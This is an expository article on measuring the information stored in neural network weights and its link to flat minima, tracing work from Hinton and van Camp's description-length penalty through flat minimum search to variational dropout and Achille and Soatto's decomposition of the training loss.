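# Information in network weights as a regulariser, and its link to flat minima

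## What it means for weights to hold information, and for a minimum to be flat

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on a collection of examples. The trained network keeps information about those examples only in its weights. The information in the weights measures how much they reveal about the training set. Weights that reveal a lot may have memorised particular examples, and a network that relies on memorised examples tends to do badly on new ones. Some researchers therefore use this quantity as a regulariser, a penalty added to the training objective to discourage such solutions.

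Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed penalising the information in a network's weights in 1993. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that weights need only a short description when they sit in a flat minimum, a region where they can move some distance while the error stays low. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, combined both ideas with the information bottleneck. Much of the later argument depends on which definitions of information and flatness a given paper uses.

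### Networks, training and overfitting

A deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result (Vidal, Bruna and colleagues, 2017, *Mathematics of Deep Learning*). One common choice of function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. In an image classifier, the last layer gives a probability p(y | x, w) for each possible label y, given the image x and the weights w.

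The cross-entropy loss used in training compares these probabilities with the correct labels. It is L(w) = −Σ log p(y | x, w), where the sum runs over all N training examples. An example adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives the correct label probability 0.5, 2.30 if it gives probability 0.1, and nothing if it gives probability 1. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Many papers average the loss over the examples, which makes any penalty added to it N times as strong relative to the loss. Here, "loss" always means the sum.

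At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch of training examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a little way in that direction. Because a batch only approximates the whole training set, each step is a step on the full loss plus some noise. Training usually ends near a local minimum, a point from which no small move lowers the loss.

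A network can have a low training loss and still predict poorly on new inputs, which is called overfitting. Achille and Soatto cite an extreme case that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found. A standard image network can learn to reproduce every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, even when the labels are replaced with random ones. Random labels follow no rule, so the network must have stored them.

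### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a random quantity, H(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), is the average number of nats needed to record its value. Memorising one random label from ten equally likely classes therefore takes log 10 = 2.30 nats. Memorising all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels after they have been randomised takes about 115,000 nats, or 21 kilobytes. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 4 megabytes, which is more than enough space to store them.

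The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution q to a distribution p is KL(q‖p) = E[log q/p], with the average taken over q. It is the average extra code length needed to describe samples of q with a code built for p. Suppose only two of the ten labels occur, equally often. A code built for ten equally likely labels uses log 10 = 2.30 nats per label, while a code built for those two needs only log 2 = 0.69. The KL divergence is the difference, 1.61 nats.

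Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For weights w and a training set D, it is I(w;D) = H(D) − H(D | w), the entropy of D minus the uncertainty about D that remains once the weights are known, and it is zero when the weights are independent of the data. If the weights narrow a label from ten equally likely candidates to two, they hold 1.61 nats of information about it. Mutual information also equals the average, over training sets, of the KL divergence between the distribution of weights given one training set and the distribution of weights over all of them.

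Random data allow a fairly direct measurement of how much weights can hold, because they contain no rule to learn, so a model can shorten the data's code only by memorising. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models of the GPT family on random data of increasing size until the amount memorised stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight from a similar experiment on small Transformers, the design behind current language models. The gap suggests that capacity depends a good deal on the model and the training recipe. Both figures are far below the 16 or 32 bits that a weight usually occupies in memory, so most of the stored digits carry no information about the data.

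### The information bottleneck, and its two uses

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to compress a signal x into a short description z while keeping what matters for predicting something else, y. Speech was one of their examples: a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave and still preserves the words. They proposed to choose the rule that turns x into z, which may be random, so as to minimise

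I(z;x) − β I(z;y).

Work on neural networks often uses another form,

H(y | z) + β I(z;x).

Dividing the 1999 expression by its β gives the later one up to a constant, because I(z;y) = H(y) − H(y | z) and H(y) does not depend on z. The new β is one over the old, so a large β preserves detail in the 1999 paper but forces compression in the later form. From here on, β has the later meaning, the penalty per nat of information. In a classifier, the cross-entropy loss takes the place of H(y | z), which makes the bottleneck look like ordinary training with a penalty added.

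Researchers have used x and z in this formula in two ways. In a bottleneck on activations, x is a new input, y its label, and z the activations of some layer. The penalty then favours activations that discard whatever in the input does not help predict the label. In a bottleneck on weights, the training set D replaces x and the weights w replace z, so the objective becomes the expected training loss plus β I(w;D). The penalty then limits how much information the weights hold about the training data. Vidal and colleagues called the two losses formally equivalent but conceptually different. They conjectured that the two are related and that the relation bears on how well a network generalises, but noted that nobody had yet shown specific bounds.

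In a deterministic network, the information I(z;x) that the activations z carry about the input x is degenerate, because a layer with a smooth, strictly increasing activation function can preserve every detail of its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that for continuous inputs I(z;x) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. For discrete inputs it is a constant, the entropy of the input, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. Adding noise to the activations is one fix, and weights need much the same treatment.

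### Why precision comes first

A weight is a real number, so writing it out exactly can take infinitely many digits, and those digits could in principle encode the whole training set. The number of nats in a single trained weight vector is therefore undefined until we specify how precisely each weight must be stored.

Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and the training loss barely changes when the weight moves by up to 0.1 in either direction. Ten cells of width 0.2 cover the range, so identifying the right cell takes log 10 = 2.30 nats, as much as memorising one random label from ten equally likely classes. If the weight can move by only 0.001 before the loss changes noticeably, covering the range requires a thousand cells, and identifying the right one takes 6.91 nats. A weight that has no effect on the loss needs only one cell, so specifying it takes 0 nats.

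In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) base their definition on the observation that a weight holds no information about the task if perturbing, pruning or randomising it leaves the loss unchanged. Instead of cells, they use two probability distributions over the weights. They fix the prior p(w) before seeing the data and place the posterior q(w | D) around the trained solution afterwards. The information in the weights is KL(q‖p). If the prior is uniform from −1 to 1 and the posterior is uniform over one cell of width 0.2, this is again log 10.

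The analyst chooses both distributions in order to measure information. The network itself keeps one fixed weight vector, the prior need not express anyone's belief, and the width of the cloud need not match the randomness of SGD. To avoid confusion, Achille and colleagues use "pre-distribution" and "post-distribution" instead of the Bayesian terms "prior" and "posterior".

The value of KL(q‖p) depends on the choice of prior. Averaged over all the training sets one might have drawn, it equals I(w;D) when the prior is the average of the posteriors over those sets, and it is larger for every other prior. Nobody can compute the average posterior for a real network, because that would mean training on every possible dataset. Papers therefore usually report the KL divergence to some convenient prior as the information in the weights. Averaged over training sets, this is an upper bound on the mutual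 information, and it may be loose.

The bottleneck objective also determines how much precision is enough. Storing a weight more precisely improves the objective as long as one more nat lowers the expected loss by more than β.

### The Hessian and the Fisher matrix

With millions of weights, tolerance to noise varies with direction. Near a minimum w\*, a small displacement δ changes the loss by approximately

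L(w\* + δ) − L(w\*) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures. A move of length d along a direction with curvature h raises the loss by ½hd², so a large curvature means that the network needs precision in that direction.

The Fisher information matrix F measures how fast the network's predicted probabilities change with the weights. For each training input, one draws a label from the network's own predictions, without using the correct label, and multiplies the gradient of that label's log-probability by its own transpose. Averaging over the drawn labels and summing over the inputs gives F. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, connects F to code length by showing that the KL divergence between the predictions at w and at w + δ is ½ δᵀFδ, up to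 terms of third order. Achille and colleagues omit the ½ from this expansion, and the same convention produces a factor of two in some of their later formulas.

For the cross-entropy loss, the Hessian is the Fisher matrix plus a leftover term, which weights the curvature of the network's outputs by how far the predictions miss the labels. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the leftover term and show that it vanishes when the network fits the data perfectly. This is the usual justification for substituting one matrix for the other at a well-trained minimum. However, as the probability of every correct label approaches 1, the Fisher matrix also shrinks towards zero, at about the same rate as the prediction errors in the leftover term. The difference between the matrices therefore becomes small in absolute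 terms, but not necessarily relative to the Fisher matrix.

A third matrix, the "empirical Fisher", uses the correct labels, whereas F uses labels drawn from the network. Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher does not in general capture curvature, and object that some papers call it just "the Fisher". A paper that reports low Fisher information may therefore have measured either F or the empirical Fisher.

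### Four measures of flatness

Comparing two minima means boiling a whole matrix, or a whole region, down to one number.

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its eigenvalues. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the expected loss by ½σ² times the trace, so the trace measures average sensitivity. *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) defines flatness by this trace.

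The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian measures how sensitive the loss is in the worst direction. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that another popular measure, ε-sharpness, depends on this eigenvalue. ε-sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a small ball around the minimum, divided by one plus the loss there.

The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so halving a small curvature lowers it by as much as halving a large one.

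The volume measure does not require the Hessian. Dinh and colleagues formalise the 1997 description of flatness as the volume of the largest connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays within a tolerance ε of its value there.

These measures can rank the same two minima in opposite orders. Take a network with two weights and compare a narrow valley, steep one way and nearly level the other, with a round bowl:

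| Measure | Valley (curvatures 100 and 0.01) | Bowl (curvatures 10 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 100.01 | 20 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 10 |
| Log-determinant | 0 | 4.61 |
| Area where the loss rises by at most 0.1 nats | 0.63 | 0.063 |

The valley is the sharper of the two minima when measured by trace or largest eigenvalue, but the flatter when measured by log-determinant or area. Its area is ten times as large. Log-determinant and area always agree for a quadratic loss, because the logarithm of the volume (here, the area) is a constant minus half the log-determinant.

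Volume is also the measure closest to code length. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) assign a solution a code of length log(V/v), where V is the volume of the whole weight space and v is the volume of the weights that make nearly the same predictions. This extends the cell counting in the one-weight example to many dimensions. A small trace forces the log-determinant down, but the valley shows that a solution with a small log-determinant can have a very large trace.

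If a single curvature is exactly zero, the log-determinant falls to minus infinity, whatever the other curvatures are. One way to avoid this is to sum the logarithms of only the k largest eigenvalues, which *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) lists among its alternative definitions of sharpness. Urdshals and colleagues instead focus on the zero curvatures. Neural networks have many redundant directions, and in their analysis, how far one can compress a network depends more on this redundancy than on the size of the remaining curvatures.

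## 1993 to 1997: short descriptions of weights and the first account of flat minima

Someone sending the correct labels for a set of inputs can use a neural network to shorten the message. A good network reduces the number of bits needed for the labels, but the message must then also describe the network. Hinton and van Camp, and then Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, trained networks to make the whole message short.

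### A message in two parts

Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length (MDL) principle ranks models by the total length of the description of the model and its errors. Hinton and van Camp applied it to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). In their setup, a sender must communicate the correct outputs to a receiver who knows only the inputs and the network's architecture. The sender trains the network, then sends its weights and, for each training example, the difference between the network's output and the correct one.

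An example from *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows why describing a model can shorten the total message. Telling the receiver which of nine codes to use takes log 9 = 2.20 nats regardless of the amount of data, while the saving from using the best code grows with the data.

An outcome to which both parties assign probability p takes −log p nats to send. For class labels, the second part of the message therefore has the length of the cross-entropy loss. Hinton and van Camp predicted real numbers instead and coded the errors with a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation σ. An error e then costs e²/2σ² plus terms that do not depend on e. If the weights get a Gaussian code too, centred on zero with standard deviation σ_w, the sender has to minimise

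Σ e²/2σ² + Σ w²/2σ_w².

This is weight decay, the old practice of adding the sum of squared weights to the training error.

Hinton and van Camp thought this code wasteful because it sends every weight at the same fine precision. A better code gives each weight only the precision it needs. Choosing that precision is still difficult, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) avoids the problem with a code that never sends the weights.

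### Noisy weights and the bits that come back

Hinton and van Camp replaced each weight by a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance. Together these form the posterior q(w | D), a cloud of weight vectors. A cloud looks more expensive to send than a point, since each weight now has two numbers. Their "bits back" argument shows that it can be far cheaper:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw one precise weight vector from the cloud, rounded to a tiny width t.
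2. The sender transmits these weights with a code built for the agreed prior p(w). A weight w costs −log t − log p(w) nats.
3. The sender transmits the errors that the network makes with these weights.
4. The receiver reconstructs the correct outputs, and so now has the whole training set. Running the same training algorithm gives the receiver the same cloud q.
5. From the cloud and the weights drawn from it, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used. For each weight there were −log t − log q(w) nats of them.

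The random bits could have carried an unrelated message that the receiver also wanted, so Hinton and van Camp subtract their number from the description length. The rounding width t cancels, so the net description length of a weight is the average of log q(w) − log p(w) over q, which is KL(q‖p).

For a Gaussian prior with mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p, and a Gaussian posterior with μ_q and σ_q, the net cost is

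log(σ_p/σ_q) + [σ_q² − σ_p² + (μ_p − μ_q)²] / 2σ_p².

With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a posterior of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and t = 0.001, the sender transmits 7.957 nats on average and gets 6.024 back, so the net description length is 1.933 nats. Rounding a thousand times more finely adds 6.908 nats to both figures and doesn't change the difference. If the posterior standard deviation can be raised to 0.5, the net length falls to 0.44 nats. It is zero when the posterior equals the prior.

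Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace bits-back coding to Chris Wallace in 1990 and credit Hinton and van Camp only with the name. They show that the expected length of the whole message is −log p(D) plus the KL divergence from the weight distribution q to the exact Bayesian posterior, where p(D) is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. The message is therefore shortest when q is the exact posterior.

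The receiver can recover the random bits used to choose the weights only by rerunning the training after receiving the labels. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) leaves open whether a message containing only the weights could be as short. The scheme also assumes that the receiver knows the prior and that the weights are independent of one another, two of the assumptions listed in *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017).

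Hinton and van Camp minimised the expected loss plus KL(q‖p), which is the bottleneck objective for the weights with β = 1. Achille and colleagues caution that the network may have memorised the labels if the KL divergence is not much smaller than the length of a message that sends them directly.

### What Hinton and van Camp could compute

Training requires the expected squared error over the distribution of weights, and the derivatives of that error. No formula gives these for a general network, but Hinton and van Camp found a way to compute them exactly for networks with one hidden layer and linear output units.

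With independent Gaussian noise on the weights, the total input to a hidden unit is Gaussian, and its mean and variance are easy to calculate. A precomputed 300-by-300 table converts these into the mean and variance of the unit's output. The output units are linear, so the mean and variance of the prediction can also be calculated. The expected squared error is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the prediction's variance. A second table supplies the derivatives for gradient descent.

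They used a mixture of five Gaussians as the prior. A prior is supposed to be fixed before seeing the data, but they adjusted the mixture's means, variances and proportions during training, so that weights could cluster around a few values and be described in few bits. They remarked that "This is a funny kind of prior!" and did not count the bits needed to send its parameters. Five means, five variances and four free proportions make 14 numbers, which is small but not negligible next to the 105 training outputs in their experiment.

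### The peptide experiment

The task was to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements each, with 105 molecules for training and 420 for testing. Their network had four hidden units and 521 weights, about five per training example. The table gives the squared test error divided by the error from always guessing the mean, so 1 means the network has learned nothing useful.

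| Method | Relative test error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
| Network, no penalty | 0.967 |
| Network, weight decay tuned on part of the training set | 0.317 |
| Network, gradually increased weight decay tuned on the test set | 0.291 |
| Linear regression, squared penalty tuned on the test set | 0.291 |
| Network, information penalty | 0.286 |

The penalised network beat weight decay without any tuning on held-out data. The 0.286 figure comes from the run with the lowest objective out of five. However, a penalised linear model came within 0.005 of that figure, although with help from the test set, so the experiment gives little evidence that the network had learned anything nonlinear. Hinton and van Camp called the results preliminary.

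They reached 0.286 only by raising the penalty in steps, from β = 0.05 to β = 1. With the full penalty from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal and negative, and the network predicted the mean for every molecule. This useless solution had the shortest total description of all, which they called "a serious embarrassment" either for the MDL principle or for their way of describing the weights.

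In their code, with σ fitted to the errors, describing N errors takes (N/2) log(mean squared error) nats plus a constant. Cutting the training error from 1 to 0.286 would therefore save (105/2) log(1/0.286), or about 66 nats. The 521 weights would shorten the total description only if they took less than 0.13 nats each on average. Equal weights add almost nothing to the description, because the adjustable prior can concentrate on their common value.

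Later work attributes much of the problem to using independent Gaussian distributions for the weights. In an experiment in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018), training with the same kind of objective effectively switched off 39 of 50 hidden units. Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved a stronger result for regression networks with one hidden layer. As the number of hidden units grows, the average prediction under the best independent Gaussian posterior goes to zero whatever the data, which does not happen under the exact Bayesian posterior.

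In their proof, setting the posterior equal to the prior gives an objective value that does not depend on the width. The best posterior must do at least as well, so its KL divergence from the prior is at most a fixed number of nats. As the width grows, this fixed amount is spread over more units and eventually cannot move the prediction away from zero. The 1993 network had only four hidden units, far from this limit, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, but it does suggest that the problem was more likely the description of the weights than the MDL principle.

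### Flat minima as large boxes

Hinton and van Camp had to choose a good prior over the weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber objected that there may be no prior that suits every architecture and training set. In *Flat Minima* (1997), they proposed to measure directly how precisely the weights at a minimum need to be specified.

Their measure of flatness is the volume of a box. They start from a weight vector w whose training error is below a tolerance, and place a box around it with every edge parallel to a weight axis. Half the edge length for weight i is Δwᵢ, the distance by which that weight may move. They choose the largest values for which moving all the weights at once, by any amount within the box, changes the network's outputs by a total squared amount of at most ε. With n weights the volume is 2ⁿ ∏ Δwᵢ, and the description length is

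−Σ log Δwᵢ,

up to a constant. An earlier version, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, presented at the NIPS conference in 1994, instead required the training error to stay below the tolerance inside the box. The 1997 definition uses the outputs alone, so the box depends on the training inputs but not on the labels. The receiver already has the inputs, so this costs nothing extra.

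To turn a box into a message, the sender repeatedly halves the interval of allowed values for each weight, writing one bit each time to record which half contains the weight. The sender stops when the remaining interval fits inside the box. Each doubling of Δwᵢ shortens the message by about one bit.

### Why each weight should be equally flat

Many boxes of the same volume can surround the same point. To choose among them, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also required that each weight, when moved alone to the edge of the box, change the outputs by the same amount.

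In a network whose single output is w₁ + 10w₂, two boxes of equal volume in weight space can have different effects on the output. The first box has half-widths of 0.1 for w₁ and 0.01 for w₂, so each weight can shift the output by up to 0.1. The second has half-widths of 0.2 and 0.005, so the weights can shift it by up to 0.2 and 0.05. The squared change in output, averaged over the box, is 0.0067 for the first and 0.0142 for the second. Specifying either box takes the same number of bits, but a random point in the first reproduces the network's output more closely on average and leaves smaller errors to describe.

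The "equal flatness" condition equalises the effect on the output across directions, so the box may be much wider in one direction than in another. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proved, using a linear approximation to the outputs, that among boxes of a given volume, one that meets this condition minimises the expected description length.

### The regulariser and the algorithm

The same linear approximation and the equal-effect condition determine every Δwᵢ. Substituting them into −Σ log Δwᵢ gives the penalty for one training input x, where oₖ is the k-th output:

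B(w, x) = ½ [ −n log ε + Σᵢ log Σₖ (∂oₖ/∂wᵢ)² + n log Σₖ ( Σᵢ |∂oₖ/∂wᵢ| / √(Σₘ (∂oₘ/∂wᵢ)²) )² ].

The first term is a constant. The middle term is small when individual weights have little effect on the outputs. For squared error, Σₖ (∂oₖ/∂wᵢ)² is, up to a constant factor, the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix for that input. The middle term is therefore, up to an additive constant, the log-determinant of that matrix with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. The last term measures how much the outputs change when all the weights change together. With a single output, the last term is also constant, and the penalty is Σ log |∂o/∂wᵢ| plus constants.

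Their algorithm, flat minimum search, uses gradient descent to minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of this penalty over the training inputs. The gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives of the outputs. Methods by Barak Pearlmutter and Martin Møller multiply a matrix of second derivatives by a vector without computing the full matrix. With a fixed number of outputs, the computation per example therefore grows only in proportion to the number of weights, as in ordinary training.

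Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not think that training several ordinary networks and keeping the flattest would give the same result. They believed that plain gradient descent moves away from flat regions. Later researchers argued nearly the opposite about SGD.

### Experiments with flat minimum search

In the first experiment, a network with 20 hidden units was trained on 200 points to classify noisy points as left or right of an axis. The lowest possible error rate on this task is 9.27%. Over ten pairs of runs, ordinary training averaged 1.22 percentage points above this minimum, and flat minimum search averaged 0.08 above it. Flat minimum search pruned all but one hidden unit and ignored the irrelevant coordinate, leaving the smallest network that solves the task.

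An experiment on a small recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at the next time step, showed how flat minimum search differs from weight decay. Flat minimum search switched off a redundant hidden unit with a connection of strength −30, the largest magnitude allowed. This weight holds the unit's output near zero, where small changes to its other incoming weights have no effect. Under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight of −30 would add about 450 nats to the description length. Flat minimum search penalises it no more than a weight near zero with the same tolerance.

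In the remaining experiments, networks predicted the direction of the DAX, the German stock index. The score is the sum of correctly predicted changes minus the sum of wrongly predicted ones, as a percentage of all changes. Each figure is an average over seven runs for the quarterly task and ten for the others. Optimal brain surgeon uses the Hessian to choose which weights to delete after training.

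| Task (training / test examples) | Ordinary training | Optimal brain surgeon | Weight decay | Flat minimum search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly (24 / 68) | 37.76 | 41.73 | 43.49 | 43.62 |
| Monthly (228 / 100) | 41.61 | 40.43 | 40.75 | 44.40 |
| Weekly (320 / 100) | 8.08 | 10.70 | 12.97 | 21.26 |

Flat minimum search shows a large gain only on the weekly task, where its worst run scored 18.09 and the worst run of weight decay scored −6.88, although the two methods pruned about the same number of weights. On the quarterly task its margin over weight decay is 0.13 points, far smaller than the spread between runs. Flat minimum search also had a slightly higher squared test error than weight decay on all three tasks, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber considered squared error irrelevant here because the aim was to predict direction. The experiments cover one market, with at most 100 test points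 per task. They compare training methods but do not test whether flatness itself caused the gains.

### A hidden prior

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber present their method as needing only a prior over functions, not a prior over weights. They define the probability of a function as the chance that weights drawn at random from some p(w) implement it, so a function has a high probability if a large region of weights implements it. This prior over functions still depends on p(w), and measuring boxes in weight space by their volume amounts to making p(w) uniform. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledge that the bits-back argument with a uniform weight prior leads to the same description length.

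The choice of prior matters because, according to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), it in effect determines the inductive bias, meaning which solutions the objective favours. A uniform prior also depends on the scale used to express the weights, which later became a central objection to flatness. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber conceded that some assumption is unavoidable, because if every target function were equally likely, no algorithm could be expected to generalise better than one that merely reduces training error. They assumed that real problems tend to have simple solutions.

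The box's edges are also parallel to the weight axes, so it cannot follow a flat region that runs diagonally. If the output is w₁ + w₂, for example, one can raise one weight and lower the other by any equal amount without changing the output. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber recognised that their boxes may understate the flat volume. Urdshals and colleagues object more broadly that classical description-length arguments, including this one, assume that different weights always give different functions, which is false for neural networks.

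### Why neither method reached large networks

In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves observed that the 1993 approach had not been widely used in eighteen years, and attributed this to integrals that have no closed-form solution for most architectures. He estimated the integrals by drawing a random weight vector from the distribution over weights for each training sequence and computing ordinary gradients at that vector. This worked for any network trainable by gradient descent.

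Graves tested it on a speech-recognition network with 139,536 weights. The network's error rate in identifying phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, was 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for unpenalised training with early stopping. The message, including the weights, was 0.286 times as long as a plain code for the training transcriptions, so the network met Achille and colleagues' condition. Training took 384 passes through the data instead of 44. Graves also fitted the prior to the weights, but warned that the guarantee fails if the prior carries much information about the data.

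Sampling removed the need to solve the integrals analytically, but the method still favoured networks that use few of their weights. When *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) extended this kind of code to image classifiers, small networks gave the shortest messages.

For flat minimum search, the likely obstacle was that computing the penalty requires the derivative of every output with respect to every weight, for each training input. This takes little computation for a network with one output, as in the stock-market experiments, but a classifier with a thousand classes needs about a thousand backward passes per image. The method also set λ by a rule of thumb, because a principled choice would have required third derivatives, and weights that had shrunk to almost nothing sometimes needed random restarts.

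Recent methods keep the same motivation but use a different calculation. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, starts from the same sum of expected loss and KL divergence, but considers averaging the loss over many settings of the weights too inefficient and unstable. He uses sharpness-aware minimisation instead. This method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, then updates the original weights with the gradient computed at that point.

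## 2015 to 2018: the bottleneck objective for weights

Graves's sampling method produced very noisy gradients. In *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015), Kingma, Salimans and Welling reduced the noise and showed that dropout, a popular regulariser, corresponds to an objective like the one from 1993. Achille and Soatto then generalised that objective into an information bottleneck for the weights.

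### Moving the noise from weights to activations

Each training step draws weights from the posterior and computes the loss on a batch of M examples. If all M examples share one draw, an unlucky draw raises the loss on many of them at once. The variance of the estimated total loss is

N² [ Var/M + Cov·(M − 1)/M ],

where Var is the variance of the loss on one example and Cov is the covariance between the losses on two examples. A larger batch shrinks the first term but not the second. If Var is 1 and Cov is 0.1, then with a batch of 1,000 the covariance makes up 99% of the variance.

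Drawing fresh weights for every example removes the covariance, but for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs this takes a million random numbers and a separate matrix multiplication per example. The local reparameterisation trick has the same effect with far less computation. If the weights are independent Gaussians with means μᵢ and variances σᵢ², and the layer's inputs are aᵢ, then an output Σ aᵢwᵢ is also Gaussian, with mean Σ aᵢμᵢ and variance Σ aᵢ²σᵢ². The trick draws each output directly from this distribution, which takes 1,000 random numbers per example.

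Hinton and van Camp had used the same fact about Gaussian weights, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

Kingma and colleagues tested the local reparameterisation trick on a network with three hidden layers that classifies the handwritten digits in MNIST. After ten passes through the data, the variance of the gradient in the top layer was 49,000 with one weight draw per batch, 14,000 with one draw per example and 7,800 with the trick. Without noise it was 2,800. A pass through the data took 7.4 seconds with the trick and 1,635 seconds with one draw per example.

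### Dropout as noise of adjustable size

Dropout multiplies a layer's inputs by random noise during training. The original version sets each input to zero with probability p. A Gaussian version multiplies each input by a random number ε with mean 1 and variance α = p/(1 − p), so a dropout rate of 0.5 corresponds to α = 1. Noise on an input has the same effect as noise on the weights that multiply it, so dropout already gives each weight a distribution around its trained value. If every weight gets its own noise, a weight with trained value ŵ becomes w = ŵε, with mean ŵ and variance αŵ².

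Dropout training adjusts ŵ to lower the expected loss and nothing else. It can minimise expected loss plus KL(q‖p) only if the KL divergence does not depend on ŵ. Kingma and colleagues show that a single prior has this property, the log-uniform prior p(w) ∝ 1/|w|, which is flat on the scale of log|w|. With this prior, the KL divergence for one weight is

−H(w) + E[log|w|] + constant.

Multiplying ε by ŵ adds log|ŵ| to both the entropy H(w) and the average of log|w|, so the two additions cancel. A Gaussian prior would instead leave a term proportional to ŵ², which is weight decay.

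Under the log-uniform prior, every factor of ten is equally likely, so a weight is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 1 and 10. Floating-point numbers with random bits have nearly this distribution over a finite range. Kingma and colleagues therefore interpret the KL divergence as a penalty on the number of significant digits that the posterior stores.

With α fixed, the penalty is a constant and has no effect on training. Kingma and colleagues trained α along with the weights, so that the penalty pushes the noise up and the loss pushes it down. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, learned noise did at least as well as fixed dropout, with the clearest gains in small networks, where the learned noise was much lower. The variant with the lowest error divided the KL divergence by three (β = 1/3).

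They capped α at 1 because training got stuck when the noise was larger. Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed the cap by treating the noise as an added term with its own variance, and gave each weight its own α. They then deleted weights with very large α, since these carry no usable signal. This reduced the number of weights up to 280-fold in small networks that classify digits and up to 68-fold in a deeper image classifier, with little loss of accuracy.

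### Splitting the training loss into four parts

Achille and Soatto started from a different question, namely why minimising the cross-entropy loss leads to overfitting. They suppose that the data come from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ, which stands for whatever regularity connects images with labels. Nature draws θ, then the training set D, consisting of images x and labels y. Training then produces weights w from the distribution q(w | D). Averaged over all of this, the cross-entropy loss equals

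H(y | x, θ) + I(θ; y | x, w) + E[KL(p(y | x, w) ‖ q(y | x, w))] − I(y; w | x, θ).

- The intrinsic error, H(y | x, θ), is the uncertainty about the labels that remains even for someone who knows θ.
- The sufficiency term, I(θ; y | x, w), is the information about θ that the labels contain and the weights have missed. It is zero when the weights have captured all of it.
- The efficiency term compares the network's predictions, q(y | x, w), with the best predictions of the training labels that anyone could make from the same weights, p(y | x, w). It is zero when the network makes full use of its weights.
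- The overfitting term, I(y; w | x, θ), is the information about the labels that the weights hold beyond what θ explains. Its sign is negative, so memorising labels lowers the loss.

The proof has two steps. First, cross-entropy is the entropy H(y | x, w) plus the efficiency term. Second, H(y | x, w) − H(y | x, θ) equals the sufficiency term minus the overfitting term. Both of these terms are mutual informations, and when they are expanded into entropies, H(y | x, w, θ) appears in each and cancels.

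A small example shows the sizes involved. Take 1,000 images in two classes. One of 1,024 equally likely rules determines the class of each image, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Someone who knows the rule is still uncertain by 0.325 nats per label, or 325 nats in all. Identifying the rule takes only log 1,024 = 6.9 nats, and the rules differ enough for 1,000 labels to reveal the right one. Three networks then have these losses, in nats:

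| Network | Loss | Intrinsic error | Sufficiency | Efficiency | Overfitting | Information in the weights about the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each class probability 0.5 | 693 | 325 | 7 | 361 | 0 | 0 |
| Applies the rule with probability 0.9 | 325 | 325 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Stores every label | 0 | 325 | 0 | 0 | −325 | 332 |

The training loss alone favours a network that memorises the label of every training image, but this gives no particular reason to expect correct predictions on new images.

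### Penalising all the information in the weights

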